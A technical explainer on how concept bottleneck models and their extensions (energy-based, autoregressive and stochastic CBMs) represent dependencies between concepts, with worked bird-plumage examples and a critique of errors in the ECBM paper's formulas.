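# Conditional dependencies between concepts in concept-based interpretable models

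## Concepts, classes and conditional probabilities

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that explains its predictions through properties a person can recognise, called concepts. For example, given a photograph of a bird, it estimates whether the bird has a yellow breast, a black crown or a cone-shaped bill, and predicts the species from those estimates. The k-th of K concepts is written c_k, and equals 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. Concepts are rarely independent. Birds with yellow breasts tend to have yellow bellies, and no bird has a bill that is both cone-shaped and dagger-shaped. How well a model represents these relations, if at all, affects its explanations and what happens when a user corrects one of its concept estimates.

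### The concept bottleneck model

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Researchers had built models of this kind for faces and animals by 2009, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method for neural networks. A CBM has two parts. The concept predictor takes an input x, here an image, and computes a score for each concept, which a sigmoid function converts into a probability between 0 and 1. The label head predicts the class y, here the species, from the concepts. The model is called a bottleneck because the class prediction depends on the image only through the concepts. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, the label head is a single linear layer, so each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values.

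Training needs images with a class label and a label for every concept. Koh and colleagues compared three schedules: training the concept predictor and the head separately, with the head learning from the true concepts; training the concept predictor first and then the head on its outputs; and training both together on a weighted sum of the concept and class losses. In all three, the concept loss is a sum of one term per concept, so no term scores a combination of concepts. The resulting bird models misclassified about 3% of individual concepts and 20 to 24% of species, compared with 17.5% of species for an ordinary network without concepts.

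A soft CBM passes the predicted concept probabilities to the label head, such as 0.7 for "yellow breast", though Koh and colleagues passed the raw scores in most of their versions. A hard CBM passes only zeros and ones. Since the predicted concepts are uncertain, a hard model averages the head's output over the possible concept vectors, weighting each by its probability: p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x). The main reason to use hard values is that soft ones can carry information about the class beyond whether the concept is present.

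The bottleneck also makes intervention possible. A user who sees that the model has missed a yellow breast can replace the predicted value with the true one, and the label head then computes a new class prediction. On knee X-rays, where the task is to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues found that supplying the true values of just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 of a grade. They noted that an intervention changes a value inside the model and does not represent a change to the bird or the knee. Correcting the model's estimate of swelling can improve its predicted grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis, because swelling can still be a good predictor of it. Concepts can be related to each other in the same way, as when a yellow breast is evidence of a yellow belly but does not cause it.

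### Independence given the image

The standard CBM computes the probability of a whole concept vector by multiplying the probabilities of its entries:

p(c | x) = p(c_1 | x) × p(c_2 | x) × … × p(c_K | x)

A standard concept bottleneck model (CBM) treats the concepts as independent of each other given the image, so p(c_k | c_j, x) = p(c_k | x), and learning the value of concept j does not change the probability of concept k. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a bird whose yellow breast and yellow belly the model has both missed. When the user corrects "yellow breast", the prediction for "yellow belly" does not change. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the example of a yellow warbler. Once a user has stated that the bird's primary colour is yellow, a yellow crown should become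 more likely, which would further raise the probability of the right species. In a standard CBM, the class prediction gains only from the one corrected value. Several newer designs remove the independence assumption, but Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, reports that most extensions of the CBM still make it.

Koh and colleagues partly worked around the problem by grouping concepts by hand. Many of their bird concepts are alternative answers to one question, such as whether the wing is red or black. They had the simulated user answer each question as a whole, which replaced all the concepts in that group together. This handles relations within a group that the designer has defined in advance, but not relations between groups, such as between breast and belly concepts.

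The formula requires concepts to be independent only for each fixed image. Across many images, the predictions for breast and belly can still rise and fall together, because images of yellow birds raise both. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists this assumption among five main limitations of CBMs, but describes it as mutual independence between concepts, which is stronger than what the formula requires.

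The independence assumption does not always do harm. If the image determines every concept, each p(c_k | x) is 0 or 1, and their product represents the true distribution exactly. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) state this condition formally in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* and point out that it can fail when something blocks part of the view. Suppose a leaf hides a bird's bill, and the rest of the image makes a cone-shaped and a dagger-shaped bill equally likely. The correct distribution puts probability 0.5 on "cone only" and 0.5 on "dagger only". An independent model can give each concept 0.5, but the product then assigns 0.25 to each of the four combinations, including "both" and "neither". Half of the probability falls on combinations that no bird has, and a hard CBM will pass those combinations to its label head.

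Van Krieken and colleagues demonstrated the same arithmetic with neurosymbolic predictors, in which a neural network recognises symbols and a fixed logical rule computes the label from them. Their network received two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and had to predict whether they differed. It was given no digit labels, so it had no way to learn which shape was the 0. A well-calibrated model would split its probability evenly between "0 then 1" and "1 then 0", but the independent models could not express that split without getting the label wrong half the time. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label, and 11 of them confidently swapped the two digits. A network with one output for each combination of digits learned the even split. CBM training supplies concept labels, so such swaps are not the main danger there, but the limit on what a product can express is identical. That limit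 comes from assuming independence rather than from using concepts. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls independence a modelling choice and points to several families of models in which symbols depend on one another directly.

### Three conditional probabilities

"The probability of a yellow belly given a yellow breast" can mean three different quantities, depending on what else is held fixed.

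The class-agnostic conditional probability, p(c_k | c_j), is calculated over all classes together. An example is the share of all birds with a yellow breast that also have a yellow belly.

The class-specific conditional probability, p(c_k | c_j, y), is the probability of concept c_k given concept c_j and class y. Xu and colleagues give the example of the probability that a bird has a black crown, given that the image shows a Kentucky warbler with a black bill. Their energy-based model, which scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a class fit together, yields both this probability and the class-agnostic one.

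The instance-level conditional probability, p(c_k | c_j, x), is the probability of concept c_k in a single image x, given the value of concept c_j. For example, if a user intervenes to specify that the bird's breast in a photograph is yellow, this is the probability that its belly is yellow too.

The class-agnostic probability is a weighted average of the class-specific ones:

p(c_k | c_j) = Σ_y p(c_k | c_j, y) p(y | c_j)

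The weights are the probabilities of the classes once concept j is observed. Two concepts can therefore be related for two reasons. Observing concept j may change the probability of concept k within a class, or it may only shift the weights towards classes in which concept k is common.

Two concepts can be dependent across a dataset yet independent within each class. Suppose classes A and B are equally common. In class A, a bird has a yellow breast with probability 0.9 and, independently, a yellow belly with probability 0.9. In class B, both probabilities are 0.1, again independently. Half of all birds then have a yellow breast, and half have a yellow belly. Both features occur together in 0.81 of class A and 0.01 of class B, which makes 0.41 of all birds. A yellow breast therefore raises the probability of a yellow belly from 0.5 to p(belly | breast) = 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82, although it makes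 no difference within either class. All of the dependence comes from the class. A yellow breast makes class A 90% probable, so the probability of a yellow belly is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Suppose instead that half the members of class A have both features and the other half have neither. In orchard orioles, for example, the females have yellowish breasts and bellies, while adult males have chestnut underparts. Within class A the probability of a yellow belly is then 0.5, but it is 1 for birds with a yellow breast and 0 for birds without. The two features are now dependent even when the class is known. If class B stays as it was, the probabilities are as follows.

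| Probability of a yellow belly | Features independent within A | Half of A has both, half neither |
|---|---|---|
| Among all birds | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Given a yellow breast | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| In class A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| In class A, given a yellow breast | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| In class A, given no yellow breast | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The class-agnostic figures, 0.82 and 0.85, are almost the same, although the two populations are built quite differently. Nobody could tell from the pooled figure alone whether a model had learned a relation between breast and belly or only which species are yellow.

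Park gives a parallel example with faces, in which three in four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one in four people without earrings, because people with earrings are more likely to have dressed up. Among people known to be dressed up, three in four wear a necklace whether or not they wear earrings. The two concepts are independent here given a style of appearance rather than the class that the model has to predict, so the class is only one of the conditions under which two concepts may become independent.

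The instance-level probability depends on how much the image already shows. Suppose a branch hides the bird's whole underside and the rest of the photograph leaves classes A and B equally likely. In the original population, a user's report of a yellow breast should raise the probability of a yellow belly from 0.5 to 0.82. If the rest of the photograph instead identifies the bird as class A beyond doubt, the report should not change the probability in the original population, but should raise it from 0.5 to 1 in the altered population. If the belly is in plain view, the report should make no difference in either population. A standard CBM leaves the probability unchanged in all these cases, which is correct only where the report should make no difference.

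A standard CBM can still get the other two probabilities right. Suppose it outputs 0.9 for both concepts on half of the images and 0.1 for both on the rest. Averaged over the images, its p(belly | breast) is 0.82, as in the example. Xu and colleagues write that earlier CBMs cannot provide quantities such as p(c_k | c_j, y). That is fair in that those models contain no formula for them, but anyone can estimate them by tallying a model's predictions over a test set. The appendix of the same paper plots such estimates for an ordinary CBM.

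### Why a user would want these numbers

Each of these probabilities can be computed from people's annotations or from the model's predictions, and comparing the two is a check on what the model has learned. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024), in *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, call this kind of analysis a "sanity check" that a model captures known patterns. Their examples are that birds with grey wings tend to have grey tails, and that patients whose chest X-rays show lung lesions tend to be on support devices. If 82% of yellow-breasted birds in the annotations have yellow bellies and the model's figure is 50%, at least one of the two predictors is probably responding to something other than its named concept. Mutually exclusive concepts give a sharper test, since the probability of one given the other should be close to zero. A model that often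 predicts a cone-shaped bill and a dagger-shaped bill for the same bird has not learned bill shape coherently, however accurate each prediction may be on average. Raman and colleagues add that a model can use known exclusions to correct errors, for example by ruling out a cone-shaped bill once a user has confirmed a dagger-shaped one.

Passing the check is less conclusive than failing it, because a model could recognise the species from the bird's overall look and then output the concepts typical of that species. Its concept probabilities would reproduce the pooled relations very well, even though it had not detected any features of the breast or belly themselves.

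### The CUB dataset

How well the check separates these cases depends on the annotations, and most annotations in this field come from one dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB). It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its technical report, *CUB 200 2011*, describes 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, including 15 for belly colour. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, annotated each image. The resulting labels are noisy, as Koh and colleagues note. One worker might mark a belly as red and another might mark the same belly as rufous, a reddish brown.

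Their remedy was to take a majority vote over the images for each species and attribute. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", including any crow whose annotator saw something else. They then dropped attributes that were present in fewer than 10 species after the vote, which left 112 of the 312. Many later studies use these 112 concepts with the same voted labels, including *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), which gives the usual split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test images.

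The resulting concept labels are class-level, so they are identical for every image of a species. Koh and colleagues describe this as an approximation that mostly holds, except when a body part is out of sight or a species varies by sex or age. But in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Agreement rose only to about 84% when they limited the comparison to annotations that workers had marked as definite, so annotators' uncertainty does not explain most of the disagreement.

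The vote removes one of the two kinds of dependence, that between concepts within a species. The orchard oriole, for example, has yellow females and chestnut males, but the voted labels give it a single plumage. Each concept is then either always present or always absent within a species, so p(c_k | c_j, y) computed from these labels is 0 or 1 if species y has concept j and undefined if it does not.

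## Deriving a concept's probability from another concept and a class

The value of p(c_k | c_j, y) computed from a model can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, unlike the value computed from CUB's voted labels. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for this probability from their energy-based concept bottleneck model (ECBM), which consists of three networks. One scores how well an image fits a class, another how well the image fits each concept, and the third how well a complete set of concepts fits a class. The formula combines the concept scores of many images with the scores that link concepts to classes.

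### Energy and probability

An energy function assigns one number to each possible configuration, such as a photograph paired with a species name. A low energy means a good fit. In their conference slides, Xu and colleagues pair a picture of a bird with the words "bird", "cat" and "dog", and the correct pair has the lowest energy. The Boltzmann form converts energies into probabilities:

p(s) = exp(−E(s)) / Σ_s' exp(−E(s'))

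Here s is one configuration, and the sum runs over all configurations, so the probabilities add up to 1. For example, two configurations with energies 1 and 3 have exponentials of 0.368 and 0.050, which give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 5 to both energies changes neither probability, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. The probabilities depend only on differences between energies, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes is true of energy-based models in general.

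The denominator is called the partition function. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note in *EQ-CBM* that it is often impossible to compute directly because there are too many configurations. Song and Kingma (2021) write in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that it also makes energy-based models particularly difficult to train. In ECBM, the difficulty affects only one of the three networks.

### The three networks and their losses

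ECBM represents each class by an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Each concept has two embeddings, one for "present" and one for "absent". A standard image network, ResNet-101, turns the photograph into a list of features.

The class energy network takes the image features and a class embedding and outputs E_class(x, y). The Boltzmann form over the M classes gives p(y | x), and the training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for the correct class:

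L_class = E_class(x, y) + log Σ_m exp(−E_class(x, y_m))

Minimising the first term lowers the energy of the correct class, while minimising the second raises the energies of all classes, most strongly those that currently have high probability. With 200 bird species, the sum has 200 terms, so a computer can evaluate it exactly.

The concept energy network does the same for each concept separately. It takes the image features and the embedding for "present" or "absent", and outputs E_concept(x, c_k). Since c_k has only two values, the Boltzmann form reduces to a sigmoid of the difference between their energies:

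p(c_k = 1 | x) = sigmoid(E_concept(x, 0) − E_concept(x, 1))

This is an ordinary concept predictor in different notation. As in a standard CBM, its loss does not score combinations of concepts. An energy function does not by itself link concepts. Kim and colleagues' EQ-CBM, for example, is also energy-based, but it has a separate energy for each concept and none for combinations.

In ECBM, combinations enter through the global energy network. This takes the embeddings of all K concepts together with a class embedding, and outputs E_global(c, y). It never receives the image. A well-trained network should give a low energy to "yellow breast, yellow belly, Kentucky warbler" and a higher one to the same species with a red belly. Its loss has the same form as the class loss, but the sum runs over every concept vector as well as every class:

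L_global = E_global(c, y) + log Σ_c' Σ_m exp(−E_global(c', y_m))

Training therefore fits a joint distribution over concept vectors and classes. With 112 concepts and 200 species, the double sum has about 10^36 terms, so Xu and colleagues sum over a subset of the combinations instead, a technique called negative sampling. The loss lowers the energy of the true combination and raises the energies of the sampled wrong ones. How well this works depends on the sample, because training never directly raises the energy of a wrong combination that the sample leaves out. They also randomly perturb some of the concept–class pairs during training to make this network more robust.

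The total loss adds the three parts, with a weight of 1 on the class loss and 0.3 on each of the other two.

### Prediction by gradient descent

A standard CBM computes its prediction in one pass from image to concepts to class. ECBM instead searches for the concepts and class that have the lowest joint energy with the image:

E_joint(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + λ_c Σ_k E_concept(x, c_k) + λ_g E_global(c, y)

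Comparing all 10^36 candidates is impossible, so Xu and colleagues let each concept take any value between 0 and 1, and let the class be a list of non-negative weights that add up to 1. The search starts from initial scores for every concept and class. A sigmoid converts the concept scores into concept values. A softmax exponentiates the class scores and divides each result by their sum to give the class weights. A concept value of 0.7 gives a blend of 70% of the "present" embedding and 30% of the "absent" one. The program computes the joint energy for these blends and moves the scores a small step in the direction that lowers it, keeping the networks fixed. After many steps, it rounds each concept to 0 or 1 and selects a single class.

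The class energy lets information pass from the image to the class prediction without going through any concept, so ECBM is not a strict bottleneck. Concept prediction and class prediction also share image features. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) trained ECBM on an artificial task with an incomplete concept list and found that removing the concept terms from the loss raised accuracy by 8 percentage points. Park also objects that ECBM provides no exact likelihood for a set of concepts and needs a new optimisation for every intervention. Gradient descent can also stop at a configuration that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

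### From the networks to p(c_k | c_j, y)

The derivation of the class-specific probability uses the concept and global networks, but not the search. From the concept network it takes p(c_k | x). From the global network it takes the probability of a class given a full concept vector, which follows from holding c fixed and applying the Boltzmann form over the classes:

p(y | c) = exp(−E_global(c, y)) / Σ_m exp(−E_global(c, y_m))

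In this derivation p(y | c) plays the part of the label head. The next step is to find how often each concept vector occurs, whatever the class. For one image, Xu and colleagues multiply the concept probabilities, as a standard CBM does. Averaging over N images gives the overall probability of the concept vector:

p(c) = (1/N) Σ_n Π_k p(c_k | x_n)

Bayes' rule then combines the two parts:

p(c | y) = p(y | c) p(c) / p(y)

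The denominator p(y) is the sum of p(y | c') p(c') over all concept vectors c'. A concept vector is probable for a class if it is common among the images and the label head assigns it to that class.

Summing p(c | y) over all values of the other K − 1 concepts gives p(c_k | y), the probability of a single concept in a class. Xu and colleagues call this quantity the concept's "importance" for the class, which is misleading because a concept can be almost certain in a class and still do little to distinguish it. For example, black eyes rank among the top concepts for the black-and-white warbler, but very many birds have black eyes.

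For the class-specific conditional probability, the numerator sums over all concepts except c_k and c_j, and the denominator sums over all concepts except c_j:

p(c_k | c_j, y) = [ Σ_{all but c_k, c_j} p(y | c) p(c) ] / [ Σ_{all but c_j} p(y | c) p(c) ]

Both sums hold c_j at its known value. The denominator includes both possible values of c_k, so the probabilities of "yellow belly" and "no yellow belly" add up to 1. The factor p(y) cancels. The result is the probability that the model assigns to the concept, which may be high even when the concept is absent. Xu and colleagues describe it as the probability that the model "correctly predicts" the concept, but the formula contains no true labels.

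The class-agnostic probability is much simpler than their formula for it suggests. Adding p(y | c) over all classes gives 1 for any concept vector, so the label head drops out. The other concepts then sum to 1 as well, which leaves

p(c_k | c_j) = Σ_n p(c_k | x_n) p(c_j | x_n) / Σ_n p(c_j | x_n)

The global network therefore has no direct effect on p(c_k | c_j) as Xu and colleagues derive it. Any CBM that outputs concept probabilities can produce the same kind of number with one pass over the images. The ECBM derivation adds the class-specific probability, which does depend on the label head.

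The global network alone gives another distribution of concepts within a class if we hold y fixed and apply the Boltzmann form to E_global(c, y) over all concept vectors. This distribution would agree with the derived p(c | y) if the global network's overall distribution of concepts matched the concept network's average predictions, but training does not enforce that match.

### Errors in the printed formulas

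The steps above follow the proofs in Xu and colleagues' appendix, but the paper's final formulas contain several mistakes, so implementing them as written would give wrong numbers.

In Propositions 3.2 to 3.5, the denominator of p(y | c) is a sum of energies instead of a sum of exponentials. Equation 23 in the appendix has the correct form. Suppose the energies of classes A and B are 0 and 2 for one concept vector, and 5 and 7 for another. The energies differ by 2 in both cases, so p(A | c) should be 0.88 for both. The printed version gives 1/2 = 0.5 for the first vector and exp(−5)/12 ≈ 0.0006 for the second, making the first look about 890 times as good a match for class A. The error does not cancel in p(c | y), which compares concept vectors, because the faulty denominator differs between them. That denominator can also be zero, as with energies of −1 and 1.

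The formulas for the two conditional probabilities also have a wrong summation index. Their denominators sum over every concept except c_k, when they should leave out c_j, so the formulas give the reverse probability, p(c_j | c_k, y). The difference can be large. Suppose half the birds in a species have black bills, a tenth have black crowns, and every bird with a black crown also has a black bill. The probability of a black crown given a black bill is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, but the printed formula gives 0.1/0.1 = 1. The proofs start from the right ratio but switch to the wrong index partway through.

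Another, less visible problem is a missing normaliser. The paper replaces p(c_k | x) with exp(−E_concept(x, c_k)) and writes "proportional to" instead of an equals sign, but the normaliser differs for each image and the formula sums over images. For example, if one photograph has energies of 0 and 2.2 for a yellow belly being present and absent, the probability that it is present is 0.9. If another has energies of 7.2 and 5, the probability is 0.1. The average should be 0.5, but without the normalisers the first photograph contributes far more to both totals, and the result is 0.89.

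The class-agnostic formula also weights each class by an extra factor of its frequency, which should have cancelled. This makes almost no difference on CUB, whose species have similar numbers of photographs, but it would distort the result for a dataset with rare classes.

### Two sources of dependence

Although the concepts are independent in each image, they can be strongly dependent in the derived p(c_k | c_j, y). This dependence can come from pooling images or from the label head.

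Pooling creates dependence between two concepts when their predicted probabilities rise and fall together. In the earlier example, a model gives both "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" a probability of 0.9 in one kind of photograph and 0.1 in another, equally common kind, so its pooled p(belly | breast) is 0.82. If the label head ignores both features, this probability is also 0.82 within every class. That is reasonable if each class contains both yellow birds and birds that are not yellow, as the orchard oriole class does.

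The label head creates dependence between concepts because fixing the class rules out some combinations of them. Suppose the image gives no information about whether a bird's breast or belly is yellow, so the model assigns each concept a probability of 0.5 and all four combinations are equally likely. Suppose also that the label head assigns class A when both are yellow or neither is, and class B otherwise. Within class A, a yellow breast makes a yellow belly certain. If the class is not fixed, the probability of a yellow belly given a yellow breast is still 0.5. Statisticians call this conditioning on a collider, where two independent causes of an outcome become dependent once the outcome is fixed.

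A linear label head cannot represent the agreement rule for two classes, but simpler rules have similar effects. If class A requires at least one of the two features, three combinations remain and each has probability 1/3. For a bird in class A, the probability of a yellow belly then stays at 0.5 if the breast is yellow and rises to 1 if it is not.

The two effects can also cancel, with the label head removing exactly the dependence that pooling introduced. In the earlier example, if all photographs of the first kind show class A and all those of the second kind show class B, the features are independent within each class. By Bayes' rule, the correct label head assigns class A a probability of 0.988 when both features are present, 0.5 when one is, and 0.012 when neither is. With these values, the formula correctly gives 0.9 for a yellow belly in class A, with or without a yellow breast.

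Small errors in the label head's probabilities can break this cancellation. An overconfident label head might use 1, 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.988, 0.5 and 0.012. It would pick the same class as the correct head whenever the features agree, but the derived probability that a class A bird without a yellow breast has a yellow belly would be 1.

| Concept probabilities in each image, and label head | Belly given breast, all classes | Belly given breast, class A | Belly given no breast, class A |
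|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0.9, 0.9), half (0.1, 0.1); head ignores both features | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Same images; correct head | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Same images; overconfident head | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All (0.5, 0.5); class A if the features agree | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| All (0.5, 0.5); class A if at least one is present | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first numerical column depends only on the images, but the others change with the label head even when the concept predictions are identical. A surprising class-specific probability therefore does not prove that the concept predictor has learned an odd relation between two body parts. It may come from the label head, especially for combinations that rarely occur in training, where the head's output has had little correction.

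### The cost of the sums and the use of rounded outputs

For one pair of concepts and one bird species, the denominator of p(c_k | c_j, y) is a sum over 2^111 concept vectors, or about 2.6 × 10^33. Each vector requires evaluating the label head and averaging over thousands of images. With 20 concepts, the sum would cover only about 524,000 vectors, which is manageable, but each added concept doubles that number.

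Sampling would be a practical alternative. A program could pick a random image, draw each concept from its predicted probability, and weight the resulting vector by p(y | c). After many draws, the weighted share of vectors with c_j that also have c_k would approach the exact value. With 200 equally common species, however, only about 1/200 of the total weight would fall on any one species, so estimating rare combinations reliably would take a very large number of draws.

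Xu and colleagues took a different shortcut. They state that they implemented a "hard version" of the propositions, with outputs of 0 or 1. Each image then contributes only its rounded concept vector, since all others have probability zero. If the class is also a single predicted label, the formula reduces to the share of images with predicted class y and predicted concept j that also have predicted concept k. The same share can be computed for a standard CBM. Their released code fits this reading, as one script saves the predicted and true concepts and classes, and separate notebooks plot the conditional probabilities.

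Counting is fast, but it discards the model's uncertainty. In the first row of the table, rounding turns (0.9, 0.9) into (1, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) into (0, 0). The probability of a yellow belly given a yellow breast rises from 0.82 to 1, and mixed combinations get zero probability. Rounding also makes the numbers easier to match to CUB's voted labels. The average errors below 0.01 that Xu and colleagues report for their class-specific and class-agnostic probabilities are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the unrounded formula would be.

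### Why interventions can give a different answer

When a user corrects a concept, ECBM does not use the derived p(c_k | c_j, y). It holds the corrected concept fixed and searches again for the lowest joint energy. The corresponding probability for one image is

p(c_k | c_j, x) = [ Σ_y Σ_{all but c_k, c_j} exp(−E_joint(x, c, y)) ] / [ Σ_y Σ_{all but c_j} exp(−E_joint(x, c, y)) ]

This includes the class network, which the earlier derivation leaves out, and the global network for the individual image. ECBM therefore has two different versions of p(c | x). The derivation of the class-specific probability uses a product of independent concepts, so correcting one concept would not change the others. The joint energy links the concepts through E_global, which allows a correction to one concept to affect others.

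Prediction and the derivation of p(y | c) also weight the energies differently. During prediction, Xu and colleagues weight the class, concept and global energies 1 : 1 : 0.01, so the global energy, the only one that links concepts, has a hundredth of the weight of the others. The derivation uses the global energy at full weight.

A version of the agreement example shows how much the answers can differ. The global energy is 0 when a combination fits the class and 5 when it does not. The photograph again gives no information about the breast or belly, but its other features lead the class network to give class A a probability of 0.9. If all photographs give the two features even odds, the derived probability of a yellow belly, given a yellow breast and class A, is 0.99. If the user then reports a yellow breast, the joint energy with equal weights gives a yellow belly a probability of 0.89,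 which is lower than 0.99 mainly because class B is still possible. With the global energy at a weight of 0.01, the probability is 0.51, barely above the 0.5 before the correction.

The energy gap of 5 is arbitrary, and a trained network could have gaps large enough to offset the small weight. So the example shows only that a class-specific probability close to 1 does not guarantee that corrections in ECBM will spread, not that they fail to spread.

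## Chain, Gaussian, latent-class and graph models of concept dependence

ECBM can give two answers about the same pair of concepts because it has two versions of p(c | x). A model with one formula for p(c | x), in which concepts can depend on each other within a single image, avoids that conflict in principle. The definition of conditional probability then settles how a correction should spread:

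p(c_k | c_j, x) = p(c_k, c_j | x) / p(c_j | x)

The right-hand side can be hard to compute because the denominator again sums over the 2^111 combinations of CUB's other concepts. Chain, Gaussian, mixture and graph models can each avoid that sum, with different trade-offs.

### A chain of concepts

Any joint distribution has an equivalent form as a chain, in which each concept depends on the image and on all the concepts before it:

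p(c | x) = p(c_1 | x) × p(c_2 | c_1, x) × … × p(c_K | c_1, …, c_{K−1}, x)

In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez used this formula to build a hard CBM, now known as the autoregressive CBM, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They had observed that label heads trained on soft concepts predict classes better than heads trained on the true concepts, but lower concept accuracy and make interventions less effective. They attributed this gap to a concept list that lacks information the task needs and a concept predictor that is not expressive enough. The chain addresses the second problem. In the version that Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested, each concept has its own small network, which receives the image features and the values of all earlier concepts.

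The likelihood of a fully labelled image can be computed exactly, without sampling, by feeding the true labels into the networks and multiplying their outputs. Because each network can combine its inputs in any way, the chain can also express relations such as "never both". Prediction is slower, because drawing one concept vector takes 112 sequential steps and the label head needs many such vectors. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that evaluation on CUB took 15 times as long as with a standard hard CBM. To avoid sampling during training, they trained the label head separately on the true concepts.

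Corrections are awkward because the order is fixed. Suppose the chain places "yellow breast" before "yellow belly". For one photograph it gives the breast a probability of 0.5, and the belly 0.82 if the breast is yellow and 0.18 if it is not. When a user reports a yellow breast, the program passes a 1 to the belly network, and the belly's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.82. When a user reports a yellow belly instead, nothing happens to the breast, because the breast network has no input for the belly. Bayes' rule says that the breast should rise to 0.82 as well:

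p(breast | belly, x) = (0.5 × 0.82) / (0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.18) = 0.82

This calculation is simple with two concepts, but if 110 others stand between them in the chain, it has to sum over 2^110 combinations. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore estimate the update by importance sampling. In the usual form of this method, the program draws many concept vectors in chain order, holding the reported concepts at their reported values, and weights each draw by the probability the chain gave those values. In the example, half the draws have a yellow breast and get a weight of 0.82, and the other half get 0.18, so the weighted share with a yellow breast is near 0.82.

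The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many draws have substantial weight. If the reported value is plausible in only one draw in a thousand, the result depends on a few draws. Users mostly intervene where a model has gone wrong, so they often give answers that were improbable under the chain.

### Gaussian logits

The stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) of Vandenhirtz and colleagues treats all concepts at once and has no order. Where a standard CBM computes one logit, or raw score, per concept, SCBM computes a multivariate normal distribution over the whole vector of logits η, with mean μ(x) and covariance matrix V(x). Given the logits, each concept is an independent coin flip:

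p(c | x) = ∫ Π_k p(c_k | η_k) N(η; μ(x), V(x)) dη

If the logits for breast and belly have a positive covariance, they tend to be high or low together, which makes the two concepts dependent. The integral has no closed form, so training replaces it with an average over 100 random draws of η. The logarithm of this average is lower than the logarithm of the integral in expectation, and Park objects that SCBM therefore trains on a biased likelihood. The bias shrinks as the number of draws grows.

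The covariance matrix V can be global or amortised. All images share the global matrix, so a user can inspect the concept relations in a single table. In the amortised version, the network outputs a new matrix for each image. It predicts the lower triangle of a matrix L, which has 6,328 entries for 112 concepts, and V is computed as LLᵀ to guarantee a valid covariance. An additional loss term penalises the off-diagonal entries of the inverse of V. A zero entry means that two logits are independent given all the others, so the penalty removes weak links.

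The choice matters for photographs in which a branch hides the bird's underside. With a global matrix, a given change in the breast logit has the same effect on the belly logit in every photograph. This does little harm when the belly is in plain view, since raising a logit from −6 to −4 only raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.018. An amortised matrix, unlike a global one, can weaken the link in a photograph where the rest of the bird already identifies the species.

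Neither version handles mutually exclusive options well. In the full CUB annotations, belly colour has 15 options, and each should have a strong negative correlation with the other 14. No covariance matrix allows this, because 15 variables that are all equally correlated with one another cannot have a correlation below −1/14, or about −0.07. Learning that a hidden belly is red would then barely lower the logits of the other colours.

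#### Turning an answer into a logit

The appeal of the normal distribution is that its conditional distributions are also normal and have a simple formula. Let r stand for the revealed concepts and u for the unrevealed ones. Once the revealed logits take the value η_r, the others have

mean: μ_u + V_ur V_rr⁻¹ (η_r − μ_r)

covariance: V_uu − V_ur V_rr⁻¹ V_ru

This formula is exact, but it conditions on a logit, and the user supplies only a 0 or a 1, so SCBM has to choose a logit to represent the answer. Koh and colleagues had used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Here, that rule can move the logit in the wrong direction. Suppose the model already gives "yellow breast" a logit of 4, the 95th percentile is 3, and the user confirms the yellow breast. The confirmation lowers the logit by 1, and the formula then lowers the probability of a yellow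 belly.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead search for the logits that make the revealed answers most probable, subject to two limits. Each logit may move only towards the user's answer, and together they must stay inside the 99% confidence region of the predicted distribution:

(η_r − μ_r)ᵀ V_rr⁻¹ (η_r − μ_r) ≤ χ²(0.99)

The right-hand side is the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom per revealed concept. An optimiser solves this problem separately for every image.

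If the logits for yellow breast and yellow belly each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, both concepts start with a probability of 0.5. When the user reports a yellow breast, the breast logit moves to √6.63 = 2.58, because the limit for one concept is 6.63. The belly logit then has a mean of 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives a yellow belly a probability of 0.87.

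The region also accounts for how well several answers fit together. With two revealed concepts, the limit is 9.21. If the user reports a yellow breast and a yellow belly, each logit can reach 2.88. If the user reports a yellow breast and a belly that is not yellow, the logits can reach only 0.96 and −0.96, because that combination is unlikely under the model.

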